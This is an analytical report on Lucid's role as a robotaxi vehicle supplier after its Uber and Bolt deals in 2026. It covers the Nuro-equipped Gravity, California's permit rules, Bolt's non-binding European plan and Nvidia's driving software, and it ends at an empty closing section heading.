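# Lucid's strategy as a robotaxi vehicle supplier after its 2026 Uber and Bolt deals

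## Lucid's business and its turn to robotaxis

Lucid Group is a Nasdaq-listed American electric carmaker based in Newark, California. It sells two models, a luxury sedan called the Air and a large SUV called the Gravity. Since July 2025 it has also been trying to supply robotaxis, cars that carry paying passengers with no human driver. The American ride-hailing company Uber has agreed, on conditions, to buy at least 35,000 of them, a total that Lucid (2026) announced in April 2026. In September the European ride-hailing company Bolt announced a plan for at least 25,000 more but did not place an order. The public cannot yet pay for a ride in these cars, but the first service should open in the San Francisco Bay Area in the first quarter of 2027, according to Kothari in *Lucid Gravity Robotaxis Just Took A Major Step Toward Commercial Launch*.

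### A small carmaker with a large owner

*Lucid Production Plunges As The EV Maker Tries To Clear Inventory* (Dnistran, 2026) reports that Lucid delivered 3,806 cars in the third quarter of 2026 and built 2,954. Deliveries were down 6.7% from a year earlier, and production was down 38% from the previous quarter. Much of the fall in production was deliberate. In June Lucid cut one of the two assembly shifts at AMP-1, its Arizona factory, and began selling the cars it already had in stock. At the third-quarter pace Lucid delivers about 15,000 cars a year, so the 60,000 cars in the Uber and Bolt figures equal nearly four years of its present sales. Fleet orders on that scale would transform the company, but they would also require it to build cars far faster than it ever has.

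Lucid's second factory, AMP-2, is in Saudi Arabia. The company already assembles cars in the country but has not yet started full manufacturing there. GDN Online reported that in August 2026 Lucid was installing and commissioning the equipment for stamping, body, paint and final assembly ahead of production trials.

Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund (PIF), and its affiliate Ayar Third Investment Company together hold about 60% of Lucid's shares and have put more than $9 billion into the carmaker, according to WardsAuto. Lucid is therefore a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, meaning that one holder has most of the votes. It has needed its owners' money because it made an operating loss of roughly $3 billion in 2025. Cash is still management's first concern, and the headline of Lucid's third-quarter results, published in November, led with a 30% cut in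 cash consumption from the previous quarter (Lucid, 2026).

Most of the managers who first presented Lucid's robotaxi plan to investors are no longer responsible for carrying it out. Marc Winterhoff ran Lucid as interim chief executive from February 2025 and was in charge when it made its first deal with Uber. On 14 April 2026 the company named a permanent successor, Silvio Napoli, the former head of the Swiss elevator manufacturer Schindler. Napoli could not start until he had a US work visa, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lucid Hires New CEO as PIF, Uber Commit Another $750 Million* (2026). He took over on 1 June, when Lucid (2026) announced that Winterhoff was returning to his earlier post of chief operating officer. EVWire reported that Winterhoff left the company before the end of that month. In early July Napoli brought in a new finance chief, a new technology chief and several others,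 which WardsAuto described as essentially a replacement of the whole top management.

### Level 4 and the four jobs in a robotaxi service

Engineers grade automated driving on a scale from 0 to 5 published by the standards body SAE International. At Level 2, the car steers and brakes, but the driver has to keep watching the road. At Level 3, the driver may look away but must take over when the car signals. A Level 4 car drives itself with no human fallback, but only in set places and conditions, such as certain streets of one city or certain weather. If something fails, the car has to bring itself to a safe stop. Level 5 removes the limits on place and conditions.

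A robotaxi needs Level 4 automation because nobody on board is responsible for taking over the driving. Lucid (2025) used the phrase "eyes-off, hands-off, mind-off" for Level 4 in October 2025, when describing a separate project to build a Level 4 car for private buyers with technology from the chipmaker Nvidia. A car can be equipped for Level 4 without operating at that level. The Gravitys being tested for Uber have the necessary equipment, but until November 2026 they all drove with a human supervisor in the driver's seat.

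A robotaxi service also involves four jobs, which one company or several may do. The first is building the car. The second is supplying the driving system, meaning the sensors, computers and software that replace the driver. The third is owning the fleet and running it day to day, which includes charging, cleaning and repairs. The fourth is finding riders.

In the Uber programme, Lucid builds the car, and the Californian company Nuro supplies the driving system, the Nuro Driver, and leads the road tests. O'Melveny (2025), the law firm that advised Lucid, said in July 2025 that Uber or its fleet partners would own and operate the cars, and that riders would be able to book them only through Uber. One of the partners is Oro, an affiliate of the car-rental company Hertz, according to CleanTechnica's *Lucid Aims Another Salvo At Tesla's Robotaxi Business* (2026).

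Bolt plans to do more of the work itself. Browning (2026) reported in *Lucid and Bolt target 25,000 autonomous vehicles across Europe* that Bolt will set the requirements for the vehicle, software, safety and passenger experience, and intends to own and operate the fleet. It would draw riders from the more than 200 million customers it says it has in about 850 cities. Lucid again builds the car, this time developing it jointly with Bolt. The companies expect to use Nvidia Hyperion, a reference design for the computers and sensors that does not include the full driving software. For that software, Bolt chose Nvidia's Alpamayo Stack in October 2026, as Lambert (2026) reported in *Lucid's 25,000 Bolt robotaxis will run on Nvidia's self-driving software*. The work starts with data collection in Madrid in 2027.

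Lucid thus does one of the four jobs in each programme. It earns money by selling cars, while the fleet's owner bears the risk that a car stands idle. Lucid avoids the cost of running a taxi business but depends on other companies' driving software and apps. Neither customer relies on Lucid alone. Uber offers Waymo and Zoox robotaxis on its app in some cities and works with the driving-system developers Motional and Wayve. Bolt has partnerships with the carmaker Stellantis and the Chinese driving-system developer Pony.ai.

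### Why Lucid thinks its cars suit fleets

When Lucid (2025) reported its results in August 2025, Winterhoff presented the Uber deal as a new source of revenue for Lucid's technology. Lucid made the full argument at its Investor Day in New York on 12 March 2026.

Lucid is turning to robotaxis partly to raise its production volume. A car factory's fixed costs are much the same whether it builds a few thousand cars a quarter or many times that, so each extra car lowers the fixed cost per car. Lucid (2026) told investors that the extra volume would come chiefly from its Midsize platform, a planned family of lower-cost vehicles priced from under $50,000, which would go to both private buyers and robotaxi fleets. The logic is sound as far as it goes, and a plant working a single shift has room to benefit. Lucid is also acting out of need. Kothari attributes the turn to robotaxis to the billions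 of dollars Lucid has burned through and its struggle to raise sales of the Air and the Gravity.

The more technical part of the argument is about energy efficiency. Lucid has long built its reputation on efficient cars, which can cover the same distance with a smaller battery. By Lucid's estimate, the battery makes up 30–40% of an electric car's cost. For a range of 300 miles, a car that travels 4 miles per kilowatt-hour needs a 75-kilowatt-hour battery, while one that travels 5.5 miles per kilowatt-hour needs about 55. That battery is 27% smaller, and if its cost falls in proportion, the whole car costs about 8–11% less to build. The car also uses 27% less electricity per mile, which matters more for a taxi that is on the road all day than for a family car that is parked most of the time.

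The 5.5 in that example is Lucid's own figure, but it is for a car that neither Uber nor Bolt has asked for. At the Investor Day, Lucid showed Lunar, a concept for a two-seat robotaxi on the Midsize platform with no steering wheel or pedals. It promised around 5.5 miles per kilowatt-hour and operating costs 40% lower, but gave little further detail, according to Claims Journal (2026). Such efficiency is easier to reach in a small two-seater. The 4 miles in the comparison is only an illustration, and the advantage over a real competitor could be smaller. Kothari points out that even for the Gravity, Lucid has not disclosed how much the weight of the self-driving equipment reduces range and efficiency.

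The same engineering also speeds up charging, since a car that needs less energy per mile gains more miles from every minute at the charger. The passenger version of the Gravity can travel up to 450 miles on a charge and can add 200 miles in as little as 11 minutes, which gives a fleet owner's cars more time to earn fares. But the Gravity starts at $81,750 before the cost of any added sensors, and Lucid has not published the price of the robotaxi version. In its April announcement, Lucid therefore focused its pitch to fleet operators on the Midsize vehicles, promising faster charging, a lower starting price, and smaller batteries that give a range similar to that of competitors. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, agreed that the Midsize platform offers a clearer path to good economics per car. He knows the programme well as a customer, but Uber is also a large investor in Lucid.

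Lucid also claims that its cars are ready for autonomy in a way that others are not. According to *Inside Lucid’s autonomy-ready architecture for next-gen robotaxi operations* (Awan, 2026), most robotaxis began as cars for human drivers, whereas Lucid's platform puts autonomy first and humans second. That description is hard to reconcile with the Gravity, which Lucid sells to families and modifies for Uber, though it would fit Lunar if Lucid builds it.

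Napoli inherited this case and has kept it, though he talks less about vision and more about delivery. When he announced a general reset of the company in August 2026, he named four projects in which Lucid had to succeed: a plan to save $1.4 billion in cash during the year, the robotaxi programme with Uber and Nuro, the AMP-2 factory and the Midsize platform. Lucid thus kept the robotaxi programme while cutting jobs and output elsewhere. When the Bolt plan appeared in September, Napoli called shared driverless transport a chance to extend Lucid's technology "beyond consumer vehicles" (Lambert, 2026, *Lucid and Bolt to deploy 25,000 autonomous EVs across Europe*). The Investor Day plan had also listed licensing Lucid's vehicle platform to other companies as a source of income. Unlike selling robotaxis, licensing would bring in money without requiring Lucid to build the cars.

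### Lucid Technologies

On 2 July 2026 Napoli gave this business a separate unit, Lucid Technologies, to pursue partnerships and advanced technology in what the company regards as a fast-growing field (Lucid, 2026). Its president, Kay Stepper, is responsible for robotaxis, artificial intelligence, autonomy and driver assistance. As chief digital officer, he also runs the company's internal computer systems.

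Stepper is an electrical engineer who held senior posts at the parts maker Bosch and the chip company Qualcomm. He is one of the few leading figures who stayed with the robotaxi programme through the change of management. He was already Lucid's vice president for autonomous driving and driver assistance in January 2026, when Just Auto quoted him on the Gravity robotaxi. According to his official profile, Lucid's *Kay Stepper*, his job also includes building an operating model that can make the unit profitable in future.

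Lucid moved the Uber programme into Lucid Technologies in its August reset, and the unit also handles Lucid's side of the Bolt plan. Its other business is automated driving for private customers, for which Lucid plans to charge monthly subscriptions from 2027. Uber, Nuro, Bolt and Nvidia now have a single counterpart in Stepper, the unit's president. However, the same reorganisation made another manager, Christian Appel, responsible for delivering new vehicle platforms, so the robotaxi business still depends on a Midsize programme that Stepper does not run.

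### Timeline

The planned opening of the Uber service has slipped slightly. When the partners first announced it in July 2025, they expected to launch in a large American city in late 2026. By November 2025 they had chosen San Francisco, and Lucid (2025) also reported delivering the first cars for Nuro's engineering fleet that month. The target was still late 2026 on the May 2026 earnings call, according to MarketBeat's *Lucid Group Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), but by November 2026 it had moved to the first quarter of 2027. In the meantime, the partners had picked Houston as a second market, as InsideEVs' *After San Francisco, The Lucid Gravity Robotaxi Eyes Its Next Big Market* reported.

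| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July 2025 | Lucid, Nuro and Uber announce their robotaxi programme | O’Melveny |
| November 2025 | Lucid reports its first deliveries to Nuro's engineering fleet | Lucid |
| December 2025 | Nuro begins road tests with supervisors on board | Just Auto |
| January 2026 | The partners show a production-ready robotaxi at the CES technology fair | Just Auto |
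| 12 March 2026 | Lucid presents the Midsize platform and the Lunar concept at its Investor Day | Lucid |
| 14 April 2026 | Lucid and Uber enlarge their programme; Lucid names Napoli as chief executive | WardsAuto |
| 5 May 2026 | Lucid reports California's approval for driverless tests of the Gravity | MarketBeat |
| 1 June 2026 | Napoli takes over | Lucid |
| 2 July 2026 | Lucid creates Lucid Technologies under Stepper | Lucid |
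| August 2026 | Napoli announces the reset; Lucid delays the Midsize platform | GDN Online, Lambert |
| 17 September 2026 | Lucid and Bolt announce their plan for Europe | Browning |
| 21 October 2026 | News of Bolt's choice of Nvidia's Alpamayo Stack | Lambert |
| 24 November 2026 | Lucid, Nuro and Uber announce the first Gravity tests with no supervisor on board | Kothari |

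## The Gravity robotaxi with Nuro's driving system

The cars for Uber's first robotaxi service begin as Gravity SUVs built at Lucid's plant in Casa Grande, Arizona, according to MarkLines' *Lucid develops steering, acceleration, braking on its autonomy-ready platform*. Lucid fits Nuro's sensors and computers to the factory-built car, then sells it to Uber ready for driverless use, as EVMagz reported. Lucid and Uber call this version the Gravity Plus in their contracts.

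Nuro owns the cars now being tested, according to its *First Responder Interaction Plan* (2026), a guide for police and firefighters in Texas. Uber or its fleet partners will own the cars that carry paying passengers.

### What Lucid changes in the car

If the power steering fails in an ordinary car, the driver can still turn the wheel by force. A driverless car needs backup systems for steering, braking and powering its electronics, which carmakers often have to add to a finished model at high cost. Taoufiq Boussaid, then Lucid's finance chief, argued that the Gravity already had them and "required minimal changes" to work as a robotaxi.

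The instructions in Nuro's guide for cutting the power after a crash give some independent support for this. The Gravity has two low-voltage batteries, one beside each front suspension tower, and rescuers must disconnect both. Nuro took those instructions from Lucid's emergency manual for the regular 2025–2026 Gravity, so the second battery predates the robotaxi conversion. The claim is weaker for the sensors, because Lucid has to add lidar to the Gravity too, although Boussaid contrasted it with vehicles to which engineers have to add such equipment.

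The added equipment consists of high-resolution cameras, radar and solid-state lidar, according to The Next Web's *Uber and Nuro begin employee testing of a Lucid Gravity robotaxi*. Solid-state lidar measures distances with laser pulses and has no spinning head. Lucid's photographs of the test cars show sensors on the roof. The sensor data go to an Nvidia Drive AGX Thor computer, which runs Nuro's software. Uber designed what passengers see and touch in the cabin.

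The partners showed this design in January 2026 as "production-intent", meaning close to the version that will go into production. The cars on the road since then have been engineering vehicles. The Next Web, citing a regulatory filing, reported that Lucid expected to start producing cars for the commercial service in late 2026.

### Nuro and Uber's investment in it

Two former Google engineers founded Nuro in 2016, and its first products were small driverless vehicles that delivered groceries, according to Carscoops' *Uber Paused Self-Driving After A Fatal Crash*. The company later switched to licensing its driving system to carmakers and mobility companies, according to NVIDIA's *Ready to Roll*. The founders, Jiajun Zhu and Dave Ferguson, are now co-chief executives.

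According to O'Melveny, Zhu cited Nuro's five years of driverless operation in several cities when the partners announced their programme in July 2025. That experience is less relevant to the Gravity than it sounds. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides which driverless cars may use the state's roads. Its *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders* (2025) shows that Nuro's driverless testing permits covered only its two delivery robots, and that its permit for regular operation had a limit of 25–35 mph. Nuro could learn a good deal about pedestrians and junctions from those vehicles, but little about carrying people.

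Uber no longer develops its own driving software and has invested in Nuro instead. Nuro announced that Uber, Nvidia and the investment firm Baillie Gifford took part in a $203 million funding round that valued Nuro at $6 billion. By June 2026 Uber had committed close to $500 million to Nuro in total, according to a Reuters report that Carscoops summarised. Well over half of that commitment must lie outside the $203 million round.

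Uber is paying Nuro in stages. To receive further money, Nuro has to test without a safety driver, begin carrying passengers and expand the service in 2027. The tests announced in November appear to meet the first condition. Uber has a large stake in Nuro's success, but paying in stages lets it limit its losses if the work stalls. Lucid has no similar control over Nuro's progress.

### How the Nuro Driver controls the car

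The Nuro Driver uses the sensor data to choose a path and speed, then sends commands to the Gravity's steering, motors and brakes. Lucid's *Robotaxi Readiness* (2026) explains where Nuro's work ends and Lucid's begins, most clearly for braking. Nuro's software requests a rate of deceleration rather than a brake-line pressure, and Lucid's system works out how to achieve it. The electric motors provide part of the braking and recover energy, and the hydraulic brakes provide the rest. Duplicate pressure and position sensors report how much braking force is available. If one component fails, a backup path keeps the brakes working.

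The steering also has duplicate sensors for the angle of the wheels and the turning force. Lucid tests these systems in simulations connected to real hardware, on closed courses, in extreme temperatures and in traffic scenarios with the driving system switched on. Lucid's list of tests does not include results, so it is not evidence that the systems are reliable.

Under this arrangement, Nuro does not need to master the details of Lucid's brakes. It may also make Lucid easier to replace. Nuro advertises its system as suitable for many kinds of vehicle, and any carmaker whose vehicles accept the same simple commands and meet the same redundancy standard could in principle supply the next robotaxi.

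Nuro's Texas guide of April 2026 lists the conditions under which the Gravity may drive itself. With nobody at the wheel, the car is limited to streets with a speed limit of 45 mph or less. With a safety operator on board, it may also use highways at up to 70 mph. It can drive by day or night, in light rain and in light to moderate fog, but not in snow, ice, heavy rain or heavy fog.

If conditions go beyond those limits or a serious fault occurs, the car switches on its hazard lights and stops safely. It then waits for the weather to improve or for a remote operator to take control. A remote assistant monitors each driverless Gravity. When police pull one over, it disables its motors and locks its brakes, and it drives itself again only after an officer tells Nuro's staff that it may. After a crash, it does not try to drive itself, and Nuro tows it away.

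### The testing record

Nuro received the first test cars in September 2025, and people were still driving them manually at the end of October (Bloomberg Government, *Uber to Take on Waymo in San Francisco With Lucid Robotaxis*, 2025). The cars began driving themselves on public roads in December, at first in the Bay Area, with an operator ready to take over (Chowdhry, *Lucid, Nuro, And Uber Unveil Global Robotaxi, Begin Autonomous Road Testing*, 2026). Selected Uber employees began booking rides through the Uber app in April 2026, with a safety driver on board.

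Nuro had nearly 100 Gravitys by May 2026 and has more now. *Uber, Nuro and Lucid Pull the Safety Driver* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they have driven around the clock in the Bay Area and Houston. Before removing the safety driver, Nuro sent empty cars around its closed course in Las Vegas to practise encounters with pedestrians and with drivers who ignore the right of way. It also ran large-scale simulations.

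On 24 November 2026 the partners announced that the Gravity was driving on public roads with nobody at the wheel. The first tests cover Palo Alto, Mountain View, Los Altos and Sunnyvale, and other Bay Area cities are to follow in 2027. Kothari reports that these cars have newer hardware and software than the cars tested earlier. In Houston a safety operator still sits behind the wheel, according to GeekRadar's *Uber’s Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver’s seat empty* (2026).

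Nuro knows the first four cities well. All were on the DMV's March 2025 list of places where Nuro could test its delivery robots without a driver. They are a sensible place to start, but success there would not show how the Gravity performs in central San Francisco.

Outsiders have little data for judging the car's safety. No figures appear to be public on the Gravity's disengagements, the times a test car leaves autonomous mode. California used to require developers to report these but has abolished the requirement. The California DMV explained in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that the old reports included precautionary and routine interventions and so gave little useful information about safety. Developers must now report a test driver's takeover only when a malfunction has prevented the system from driving reliably. The new rules also require data on collisions, miles driven, hard braking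 and cars that become stuck.

These measures should be more informative once there are enough of them. For now, the public record consists of dates, places and fleet size. It shows that Nuro was confident enough to remove the driver and that the DMV was satisfied enough to allow it, but it does not include a crash rate or the number of miles on which that decision was based.

### Permits for paid rides

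Two state agencies have to approve a paid robotaxi service in California. The DMV decides whether the car may drive on public roads, while the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether it may carry passengers and charge them. Each agency issues separate permits for trials and regular service.

| Permit | Agency | What it allows | Nuro's position with the Gravity |
|---|---|---|---|
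| Testing with a driver | DMV | Road tests with a safety driver | In use since December 2025 |
| Driverless testing | DMV | Road tests with nobody at the wheel | Received in April 2026 |
| Drivered pilot | CPUC | Free passenger rides with a safety driver | Announced in May 2026 |
| Driverless pilot | CPUC | Free passenger rides with no driver | Not among the permits announced in May 2026 |
| Deployment | DMV | Driving outside a test programme | Still needed |
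| Driverless deployment | CPUC | Paid passenger rides with no driver | Still needed |

The driverless testing permit covers Santa Clara and San Mateo counties at up to 45 mph, day or night, according to Electrek. San Francisco, a separate county, is outside the permitted area. A "Bay Area" launch under the same limits would therefore serve the suburbs and towns south of the city without using the freeways that connect them.

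Nuro holds the permits because it tests the driving system. Uber or Lucid cannot simply take over the last step, paid service, because an applicant must have a DMV deployment permit and submit a plan for protecting passengers, according to CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*. It is less clear which permit covers the driverless rides that Uber's employees are due to take next. Their supervised rides began in April, before Nuro announced its first CPUC permit, so the commission may not treat staff trials as a passenger service.

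The DMV tightened its own conditions on 28 April 2026. For a car of this size, a developer must now complete 50,000 miles in each test phase, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The second 50,000 miles must be driven under the driverless testing permit, as the law firm Sidley explains in *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

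The 50,000 miles should not delay Nuro for long. Split among 100 cars, they come to 500 miles each, which a busy test car could drive in a week or two. They are also too few to prove much about safety, since Sidley cites research showing that a developer would need hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate safety from death and injury data alone.

The harder requirement is the safety case, a document in which the developer argues, with evidence, that the car is safe. It must cover at least 14 subjects. Before granting a deployment permit, the DMV must also give public notice and find that the car poses no "unreasonable risk". *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), from the law firm Covington, notes that the rules do not define this term. That gives the department wide discretion and makes its timing hard to predict.

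The DMV could still affect Lucid's sales after approval. It can restrict the size of a developer's fleet and where, how fast and in what weather its cars operate. A limit on the number of Gravitys in California would reduce Uber's immediate need for more of them, however well Lucid built the cars. Some changes to a service also require a modified permit, which involves additional mileage and paperwork.

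Texas may be simpler in one respect, because California is the only state that requires a specific number of test miles. Uber plans to open in Houston in mid-2027.

### The delay to 2027

Faisal and GeekRadar report that the Bay Area launch has slipped from late 2026 to the first quarter of 2027, but neither gives a reason. In June, the partners still expected to launch by the end of the year.

Nuro received the testing permit in April but did not announce its first public tests without a driver until late November, about seven months later. In the meantime it upgraded the cars and continued supervised testing. This suggests that the permit was not what delayed the tests. The technology probably needed more work, although Nuro may also have been waiting for the upgraded cars.

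The new date leaves little time to deal with another problem. Faisal calls the driverless tests the last major milestone before paying riders, but both deployment permits have to come after them. By the end of March 2027, Nuro must complete its driverless miles and satisfy the DMV, and only then can it meet the CPUC's condition for charging fares. A launch that quarter is possible, but it depends on both agencies, and neither has publicly committed to the partners' timetable.

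### The ride and the Gravity as a taxi

Passengers book the car through the Uber app. During the ride, a screen shows the route ahead and what the car is doing. In one image Lucid published, the Gravity has stopped before a right turn, and the screen shows that the car is waiting for pedestrians. A passenger in the back may not be able to see them and has no driver to ask. GeekRadar reports that passengers can also contact support or tell the car to pull over.

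The Gravity's greatest strength as a robotaxi is its range of up to 450 miles. At an average of 20 mph in town, it could in principle drive for more than 22 hours on one charge. The robotaxi will have less range than the passenger car because it carries extra weight and its computer uses power all day, but with three-quarters of the range it could still drive for about 17 hours.

How quickly a Gravity can charge depends on the depot as well as the car. The Gravity needs 400 kilowatts to add 200 miles in 11 minutes. InsideEVs reports that Uber's Houston depot will have 40 fast chargers and access to four megawatts of power. That is enough for ten Gravitys at their peak rate. With all 40 chargers in use, each car would get 100 kilowatts on average, and adding 200 miles could take up to 44 minutes. Uber can avoid much of this slowdown by spreading charging over the day, which a long range makes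 easier. For a fleet with its own depot, battery size may therefore matter more than charging speed.

The main drawback is the price, which starts at $81,750 before any self-driving hardware. The cheapest version may not have the 450-mile range, which is the longest of any version. If a robotaxi lasts 300,000 miles and has no resale value, an $81,750 car costs about 27 cents a mile, compared with 17 cents for a $50,000 car. The difference on a ten-mile trip is roughly a dollar, or more once the fleet owner counts the miles driven without a passenger.

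That is a disadvantage, but a manageable one for a service that Lucid (2025) presents as luxury ride-hailing. Uber could recover an extra dollar from riders who want a large, quiet car, but this would be harder on everyday trips, which would have to make up most of the work for a fleet of tens of thousands. The calculation also leaves out the sensors and the computer, whose cost the partners have not disclosed. If that equipment is expensive, the price of the car and any saving from a cheaper Lucid model will matter less to the total.

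## The Bolt plan for Europe and the approval rules it faces

Bolt is a ride-hailing company from Tallinn, Estonia, that also offers car-sharing, scooters and deliveries. In *Bolt, Pony.ai and Stellantis to launch autonomous mobility testing program in Luxembourg*, its founder and chief executive, Markus Villig, called it the only independent ride-hailing platform founded in Europe that competes worldwide. About 4.5 million drivers and couriers work through Bolt, according to Lambert. The company wants 100,000 autonomous vehicles on its platform by 2035, or roughly one for every 45 of those drivers and couriers. The robotaxis could take a larger share of rides than that ratio suggests, because a driverless car can run most of the day and many drivers work part-time.

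Lucid would supply a quarter of the 100,000 vehicles, but Bolt had already agreed in December 2025 to work with Stellantis on Level 4 vehicles for Europe, as Browning reports. In June 2026 Bolt and Stellantis brought in Pony.ai for the Luxembourg programme, which uses a midsize van and is meant to be ready for driverless operation by the end of the pilot. Unlike Lucid, which builds no cars in Europe, Stellantis builds them in several countries there. The Lucid plan is the largest Bolt has announced, but Bolt could turn to Stellantis if Lucid is late.

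### The announcement of 17 September 2026

Lucid (2026) announced that Bolt "aims to deploy" at least 25,000 autonomous Lucid vehicles across major European cities. These Level 4 cars will use the Midsize platform. Lucid and Bolt plan to work together from the product stage to develop an "ADS-ready" vehicle, which has the necessary backup systems and places for the sensors and computers of an automated driving system (ADS).

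Joint development could save money because engineers who know a robotaxi's needs early can plan the wiring, cooling and sensor mounts before the factory buys its tools. With the Gravity, Lucid adds lidar and other equipment to each vehicle after building it. It is unclear how much of the Midsize design can still change. Lucid was already preparing the first Midsize model, the Cosmos, for production when it signed with Bolt, so the basic body and battery are probably settled. Bolt will probably have the most influence on the cabin, the sensors and the equipment for cleaning and maintenance.

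A dedicated unit, Bolt Autonomous Driving Solutions, will run the programme. It has to build depots and operating systems and reach agreements with cities. Owning the fleet would be a large change for Bolt, whose drivers normally bring their own cars. At $50,000 each, 25,000 cars would cost $1.25 billion before any self-driving equipment. Bolt could lease them or bring in outside investors, but it has not announced how it would pay.

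### A memorandum without an order

The plan does not include an order, a payment or a deployment schedule. Holloway (2026), in *Lucid shares jump on Bolt robotaxi deal, but gaps remain*, noted on the day of the announcement that the deal included no firm order. Bolt's target of 100,000 vehicles by 2035 covers all suppliers, and the companies gave no date for the 25,000 from Lucid.

According to 财联社's *Lucid押注自动驾驶“翻身”* (2026), a report by a Chinese financial news service, the two companies signed only a memorandum of understanding. Such a document usually records what companies intend to do and leaves prices, quantities and penalties to later contracts, though some clauses, such as those on confidentiality, may be binding. The text does not appear to be public, and the detail comes from a single report, but it is consistent with the other available evidence. Lucid wrote of what Bolt "aims"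 to do, and Bolt "intends" to own a fleet that is "expected" to use Nvidia's hardware. Lucid would have had good reason to use firmer language if it had already sold 25,000 vehicles to Bolt.

财联社 also reported Napoli as saying that Lucid planned to release its first autonomous vehicles in 2028 at the earliest, on its mass-market platform. Napoli must have meant the first on the Midsize platform, because the Gravity should carry paying riders in 2027. The date is plausible, since Lucid has delayed the Cosmos until 2027 and a robotaxi version would take longer. But the remark comes from a single translated account and doesn't specify volume, so even a few dozen cars in December 2028 would be consistent with it.

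Napoli said the deal matters to Lucid now because it would help the company raise output at its new Saudi factory and because it gave the board and investors more confidence in the company's direction. The increase in output depends on orders that Bolt has not placed, but the announcement could build confidence without any sales, and Lucid's shares rose on the news. Carmakers and their customers commonly sign a memorandum before they negotiate a contract, so the lack of orders does not make the plan a publicity exercise.

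A purchase contract would be easy to recognise. US securities rules require listed companies to report material binding agreements outside their ordinary business within four business days, and Lucid would want to publicise the deal anyway.

### Nvidia Hyperion and the Alpamayo Stack

The partners chose the driving system in two steps. In September they named only the hardware design, Nvidia Hyperion, and Bolt said it would add autonomous-driving partners later.

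A common set of hardware spares each carmaker from designing its own and makes the whole system easier to test. Carmakers can still choose their software. Volkswagen's commercial vehicle division, for instance, has shown a driverless ID. Buzz van with Hyperion that can take different driving systems, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达GTC柏林扩大欧洲自动驾驶合作* (2026), a Chinese report on Nvidia's Berlin conference.

On 21 October Bolt filled the gap with Nvidia's driving software, the Alpamayo Stack. Lambert says it combines what Nvidia calls "reasoning AI" with classical perception and planning. A classical system has separate parts for identifying the objects around the car, predicting how they will move, and selecting a path, so engineers can check each part separately. A reasoning model is better suited to scenes that no engineer foresaw, such as a delivery van blocking a lane while its driver waves traffic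 past, but its decisions are harder to verify. Using both gives Nvidia the model's flexibility alongside software whose limits it can define. Nvidia's Halos safety tools run on top.

Nvidia also uses the name Alpamayo for a family of AI models that it publishes for developers, which are separate from the software that Bolt chose. In June, NVIDIA (2026) released Alpamayo 2 Super, an open model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers a neural network learns in training). The model takes in camera images, reasons about them in language and produces driving actions. Nvidia released it with AlpaGym, a system that trains models by having them drive in simulation and learn from the consequences of their decisions.

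A model of that size is demanding for a car's computer, so Nvidia presented Alpamayo 2 Edge, a much smaller model with two billion parameters, at the Berlin conference. It works on the Drive AGX Thor, the computer used in the Gravity robotaxi, and is meant to run ten times a second, according to 凤凰网. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 1.4 metres between runs. Nvidia has not said which model the cars for Bolt will use.

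Bolt's choice was unsurprising because it had already agreed with Nvidia in March 2026 to combine data from its ride-hailing and car-sharing fleets with Nvidia's models and to use Hyperion for the finished system, as Autonomous Vehicle International reported. According to Engadget's *NVIDIA and Bolt team up for European robotaxis* (2026), Bolt will use Nvidia's Cosmos tool to search its driving records for useful scenes and Omniverse to turn those scenes into virtual copies of real streets. Cosmos will then generate variations on them, and the driving model will learn from the enlarged collection. The partnership gives Bolt technology that it could not afford to develop alone, in exchange for its business and European driving data.

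The arrangement weakens Lucid's position because Bolt and Nvidia will adapt the software to European roads and plan to install it in cars from several manufacturers, of which Lucid is the first. NVIDIA (2026) announced in March that BYD, Geely, Isuzu and Nissan were building vehicles ready for Level 4 on Hyperion, and Volvo Cars has since chosen both Hyperion and the Alpamayo Stack. Once the software works on one Hyperion car, moving it to another should be easier than starting again. Lucid will then have to compete on price, efficiency and delivery dates to keep Bolt's business.

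Nvidia's software also has less experience carrying passengers than its prominence suggests. The company plans to launch robotaxis on its full software with Uber in Los Angeles and San Francisco in the first half of 2027, and in 28 markets by 2028. If those services open on time, Bolt can learn from them before starting its own. It will also compete with Uber, which will use the same supplier, so Bolt's advantage would have to come from the European data, its costs and its relations with cities.

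### Data collection in Madrid

Bolt's European programme will start in Madrid in 2027, according to Economía Digital's *Bolt entra en la batalla de los robotaxis en Madrid con Nvidia* (2026). At first, the cars will record real driving without carrying riders, so that Bolt and Nvidia can develop the software and test it against Spanish traffic. Even this work needs official approval. El Español's *Bolt entra en la guerra del taxi autónomo en Madrid* (2026) announced a service for 2027, but Lambert's fuller account of the plan does not support that date.

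Bolt has a great deal of data from its ordinary business, but much of it probably shows where cars went and how fast. A driving model also needs data from cameras, radar and lidar mounted at the same height and angle as on the finished robotaxi. The Madrid cars can provide this if they carry the Hyperion sensors. The cars can also record local habits that a model trained mainly in America may handle badly, such as scooters moving between lanes or vans double-parking on narrow streets.

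None of this work requires the cars to drive themselves. Bolt can collect the data with human drivers, as Nuro did when it first received its Gravitys. Bolt will learn little in this phase about whether passengers like the service, whether it can run a depot or what a ride costs. The phase will also add little to Lucid's sales, because a few dozen cars can record more driving than engineers can readily use.

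Bolt has not named the model it will use. If it wants a Midsize car, it may have to wait or start with prototypes. It could use Gravitys instead, but their sensors would sit higher and further apart, so some of the data would be less useful for a Midsize car. Hyperion's standard sensor set only partly solves this problem.

Nuro's work with the Gravity is a rough guide to the timing of the next steps, with paid rides planned to start about a year and a half after its first test cars. At that pace, a Madrid programme that began in January 2027 could lead to paid rides in the summer of 2028, and one that began in December 2027 could do so in mid-2029. Bolt may not match that pace, because Nuro had a finished car from the start and years of experience with driverless delivery vehicles.

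Jevgeni Kabanov, who heads Bolt's work on autonomous driving, praised the Madrid region for "pioneering a structured framework for commercial autonomous mobility". Browning reported in September that Uber and the Chinese driving-system developer WeRide had received Spain's first national permit for Level 4 vehicles, so Bolt's largest rival already has permission to operate there. Germany and France are the next important markets.

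### How the plan compares with Uber's contract

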